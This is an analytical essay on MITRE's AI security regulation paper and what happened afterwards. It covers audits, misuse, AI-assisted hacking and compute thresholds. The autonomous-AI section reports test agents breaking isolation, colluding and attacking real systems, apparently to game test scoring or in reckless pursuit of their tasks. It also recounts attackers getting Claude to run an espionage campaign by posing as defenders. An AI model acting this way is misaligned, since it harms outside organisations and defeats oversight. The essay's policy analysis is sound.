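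The federal government currently relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, to carry out a voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September. This commitment creates no new agency, which fits MITRE's view, but the audits cover developers rather than particular uses of AI.

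### How people received the paper

The trade press covered the paper briefly. Cooper (2023), in *MITRE Outlines Regulatory Considerations for AI Security*, summarised the three categories and the priority for each in a few paragraphs the day after publication, but did not mention the argument against a single agency.

Clancy's article for Federal Times brought the proposals to more government readers. He cited a MITRE-Harris Poll survey in which only 48% of Americans thought AI was safe and secure, 78% were very or somewhat concerned about malicious use, and 82% favoured government regulation. These figures show support for regulation in general, but not whether the public would prefer the FDA or a new agency to do it.

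A later page by the security company Palo Alto Networks, *MITRE's Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security*, presents the paper as guidelines for developing and evaluating AI systems, although MITRE addressed most of its recommendations to regulators and lawmakers. A developer who relied on the page could easily mistake the policy proposal for a technical standard. The page also misdescribes ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, as a tool for matching AI systems to laws and standards, but describes it correctly further down.

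MITRE reused the paper in its July 2024 memo for the next administration, listing it first among the resources. The memo kept the preference for sector-specific requirements but added more central coordination. A committee of White House officials, agencies and industry would help turn policy into practice, and a task force would propose updates to regulation. MITRE also asked for a programme to monitor how adversaries use AI, and for an executive order requiring audit trails and making developers disclose their training data and the foundation models they had built on. Developers would have to make these disclosures however their systems were used, so MITRE had moved slightly towards regulating the model rather than its use.

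The memo's last recommendation was a National AI Center of Excellence. The center would share lessons among sector regulators, improve AI assurance methods and do its own research. It would have no regulatory power, so it could tell the FDA what another regulator had learned about a faulty model but could not order the developer to fix it.

None of this shows that the paper influenced the measures of 2026. Montgomery had defended regulating AI by its use in the Senate a month before MITRE published, and others were making similar arguments that summer. An executive order that relies on existing agencies could have drawn on any of these arguments as much as on the paper.

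## Misuse, autonomous AI and limits on development

Criminal law mostly punishes people who cause harm on purpose, and MITRE wanted to treat the misuse of AI the same way. MITRE thought it neither feasible nor desirable to stop people from using AI to extend their abilities, or to hold the AI itself accountable. It wanted to hold the person who misuses AI accountable instead, and auditability would give courts the evidence to do so. The records were meant to cover people's intent as well as their actions.

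### Records, penalties and monitoring

Such records are easiest to keep when a company runs the model on its own computers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for 200 versions of a letter from a bank, the company can record the account, the requests and the replies, and the police may be able to identify the fraudster from a payment card. Intent is harder to establish, because a security consultant and a thief might ask the same question about a software flaw. MITRE did not specify who would keep the records, for how long, or who could read them.

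"A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security" recommends penalties that rise with the harm done. It also calls for the law to define the harms clearly and to separate deliberate acts from "AI accidents", a concept expected to change with the technology.

Punishment comes after the harm, however, and MITRE conceded that some people could stay anonymous despite the records. It was especially worried about fake content that might sway a national election, so it suggested that regulators require AI companies to let an independent watchdog, and perhaps the public, follow trends in real time. The watchdog might also see content "within privacy bounds". MITRE did not define those bounds, which is a serious omission, since anyone looking for propaganda this way would also have to read a lot of innocent material.

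### The hacking forecast

MITRE forecast that hackers could have an AI "co-pilot" in active use before the end of 2023. The first good evidence of this came in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI published joint findings on five hacking groups linked to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China.

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes fairly modest uses. A Russian military intelligence group active in the war in Ukraine looked up satellite and radar technology and got help with basic scripts. A North Korean group drafted material for phishing emails and read about publicly known software flaws. One Chinese group's use throughout 2023 appeared "exploratory" and resembled using a search engine. Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*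 (2024) that it had closed the groups' accounts, and judged that its models gave hackers only "limited, incremental" help.

State hackers were therefore using language models in 2023, but as research assistants rather than as the co-pilot MITRE described. On this evidence, the forecast was too early. However, MITRE said only that this "could" happen, and the two companies could not see activity on other people's systems.

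By September 2025, attackers clearly had the AI co-pilot that MITRE had forecast. That month, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were very probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the company's model Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The campaign still went beyond MITRE's forecast, because the AI carried out most of the attack instead of advising on it.

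A year later such attacks were common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned of a shift towards largely automated attacks, with campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026).

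MITRE was right to expect more hacking of a familiar kind. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their AI tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them.

### Attackers who run their own models

The 2025 espionage case supports MITRE's proposal for monitoring more than its proposal for penalties. Records helped Anthropic map the campaign over ten days, while it banned accounts as it found them, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. This disrupted the attackers but didn't punish them, and a government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over for trial. The attackers had also told Claude that they were doing defensive security work, so a record of their stated intent would have been misleading until somebody looked at the whole pattern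 of activity.

Auditability is a much weaker protection against misuse of open models, which anyone can download and run. Attackers who run one on their own machines hold the only records of what they asked it to do, and can delete them. A legal duty to keep logs would affect only people who chose to comply. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with either cheap open models or access to other companies' models bought from illegal resellers. The AI company does have records of what a reseller's customers asked for, but probably under the reseller's account.

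In July 2026, hackers were still more likely to choose Claude or ChatGPT because open models took more expertise and computing resources, a security analyst told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). The most capable attackers may be an exception. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that they may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understate their activity. Auditability may therefore work best against less dangerous attackers.

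MITRE did not discuss this problem. The open-source AI that helps smaller companies also lets a criminal work without an account anywhere.

Investigators can still use the victims' records. The FBI published traces left by Artex, a security-testing program that attackers had adopted, and the NCSC considered such tools easy to detect, at least for now. Investigators can use these traces to detect an attack without learning who was behind it. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no culprits and reported no arrests in its announcement. Higher penalties do little to deter people who don't expect the police to identify them.

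### Protecting critical infrastructure

If punishment fails to deter attackers, defending their targets matters more. MITRE wanted the federal government to review its plans for critical infrastructure in light of the speed and scale of AI attacks. The review would focus on computer systems that control physical equipment, where an intruder could injure people or cause damage. MITRE also proposed automated red teaming, in which software attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

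The evidence from 2026 strongly supports this advice. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the growing risk on weaknesses organisations had tolerated for too long (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years.

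MITRE did not mention that attackers can also use automated red-teaming tools. The attack software that worried the NCSC in November was originally designed for red teaming. Defenders do need such tools, and AI is already helping to fix flaws. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Martin also reported that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, had warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

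In October 2023, MITRE reported in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* that a decade of voluntary cybersecurity guidance had not led to a common minimum set of practices across critical infrastructure sectors. The sectors that had made the most progress, such as electricity, were mostly those with a history of security regulation. This is good evidence for sector regulators with binding powers, and a reason to doubt that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, will be enough.

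### AI that acts by itself

MITRE expected less near-term harm from AI with agency than from misuse. It regarded purpose as "an inherently human quality" that an AI system would either receive as an instruction or infer from human behaviour and writing. It therefore wanted to hold people responsible for the goals they gave to AI, whether or not they meant to cause harm.

MITRE also wanted more federal money for alignment research, to reduce the risk that people would give AI dangerous tasks or that AI would develop unwanted behaviour. The money would first fund a common vocabulary and framework. Officials could then check whether proposals for federally funded AI research complied with alignment principles, much as they check research on human subjects.

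In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

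Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

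The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, confirmed 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were "unprompted" attacks on real people and organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

These incidents support much of MITRE's advice. The agents broke into ordinary computer systems, so better security at the target would have helped, as it does against human attackers. MITRE's proposal for safe research environments was meant to prevent such failures of isolation during tests. Misuse also remains more common than autonomous attacks, since the known autonomous attacks came from a handful of tests while criminals were attacking organisations around the world.

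The incidents fit less well with the idea that dangerous goals come from a human. People set the original tasks, and the agents may well have pursued high scores because their training rewarded it, but nobody asked them to attack outsiders. MITRE had suggested that it might not matter whether an agent could arrive at a harmful sub-task by itself. It does matter for prevention, because the people running these tests were not criminals, so deterring criminals would not have stopped the attacks.

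That makes alignment research more important than its place near the end of MITRE's list suggests. But MITRE's plan for it would have had limited reach, because a check on federally funded proposals would not cover the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run with their own money.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The suit directly tests accountability for harm that nobody intended.

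MITRE wanted penalties even for researchers who unintentionally give an AI system goals that lead to harm. That could cover OpenAI, which set the test its agents were trying to pass. The test itself was reasonable, though, and California's complaint is about the safeguards around it. MITRE's wording focuses on the goal, but it is often more useful to ask whether the developer took enough care over what the system might do to achieve it.

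MITRE also did not say how careless a developer must be before a penalty applies. It wanted the law to distinguish researchers who took precautions from bad actors, but to hold both accountable. If penalties depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, every published incident weakens a developer's defense. OpenAI can argue that the July attack was a surprise, but a company whose agents do the same thing in 2027 will find that argument much harder to make.

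Auditability is likely to be more useful for autonomous AI than against criminals. A developer that tests its own agents can record everything they do, and METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable, so the suit shows only that a state is willing to sue a developer for unintended harm.

### Limits on research and compute

MITRE opposed limits on research towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It argued that such limits would also block beneficial advances and probably be impractical to apply worldwide.

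The paper argues in more detail against limiting compute. Supporters of limits had compared controlling AI chips to controlling enriched uranium. MITRE replied that a worldwide limit would be extremely hard to implement, and that the countries backing it would have to be prepared to use military force against a country that trained too advanced a model. If only some countries joined, their rivals would gain an advantage. MITRE also said that developers were already finding ways to rely less on compute.

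The objection about rivals is strong against a cap that binds only American companies, but it doesn't apply to every partial limit. In 2022, US officials ordered the chipmaker Nvidia to stop selling its top AI chips to China, which MITRE cited in an endnote. That order restricted a rival's compute without limiting what American developers could train.

MITRE cited only one source for the claim about efficiency, the 2021 paper *LoRA* by Hu, Shen and colleagues. LoRA adapts a trained model by keeping its original weights (the numbers a model learns in training) unchanged and learning a small correction to them. If W is a grid of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where BA is the product of two much thinner grids, B and A.

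In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, one such grid might have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. With a correction of rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, and together they contain about 98,000 numbers. Hu and colleagues trained up to 10,000 times fewer weights and reduced the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. But training was only about 25% faster, because the computer still has to run the whole original model.

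LoRA is poor evidence for MITRE's point because it reduces the compute needed to adapt a trained model, while a compute limit would apply to the original training. However, once a developer publishes a powerful model, others can use LoRA to adapt it for their own purposes with far less compute than any limit would catch.

MITRE's conclusion was sound, but its citation did not support it. Better evidence came in 2024, when Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months.

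Lawmakers have mostly used compute as a threshold for extra duties, rather than as the kind of cap that MITRE criticized. Developers may still train models above the threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, as would the federal FRONTIER Act. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above the same figure, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

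The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training starts, and so few companies can afford the largest runs that a threshold exempts almost everyone else. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, then basing safety measures on the findings.

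Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when answering, which a threshold on training compute does not measure.

These objections are persuasive against using a fixed threshold alone to decide whether a model is dangerous, but weaker against using one as a first filter that regulators revise regularly and combine with tests of what models can do. MITRE's other objections are also much weaker, since a duty to test a model and publish a safety plan needs no worldwide treaty and costs little compared with training. But regulators cannot use a threshold to recall an open model that attackers have already downloaded.
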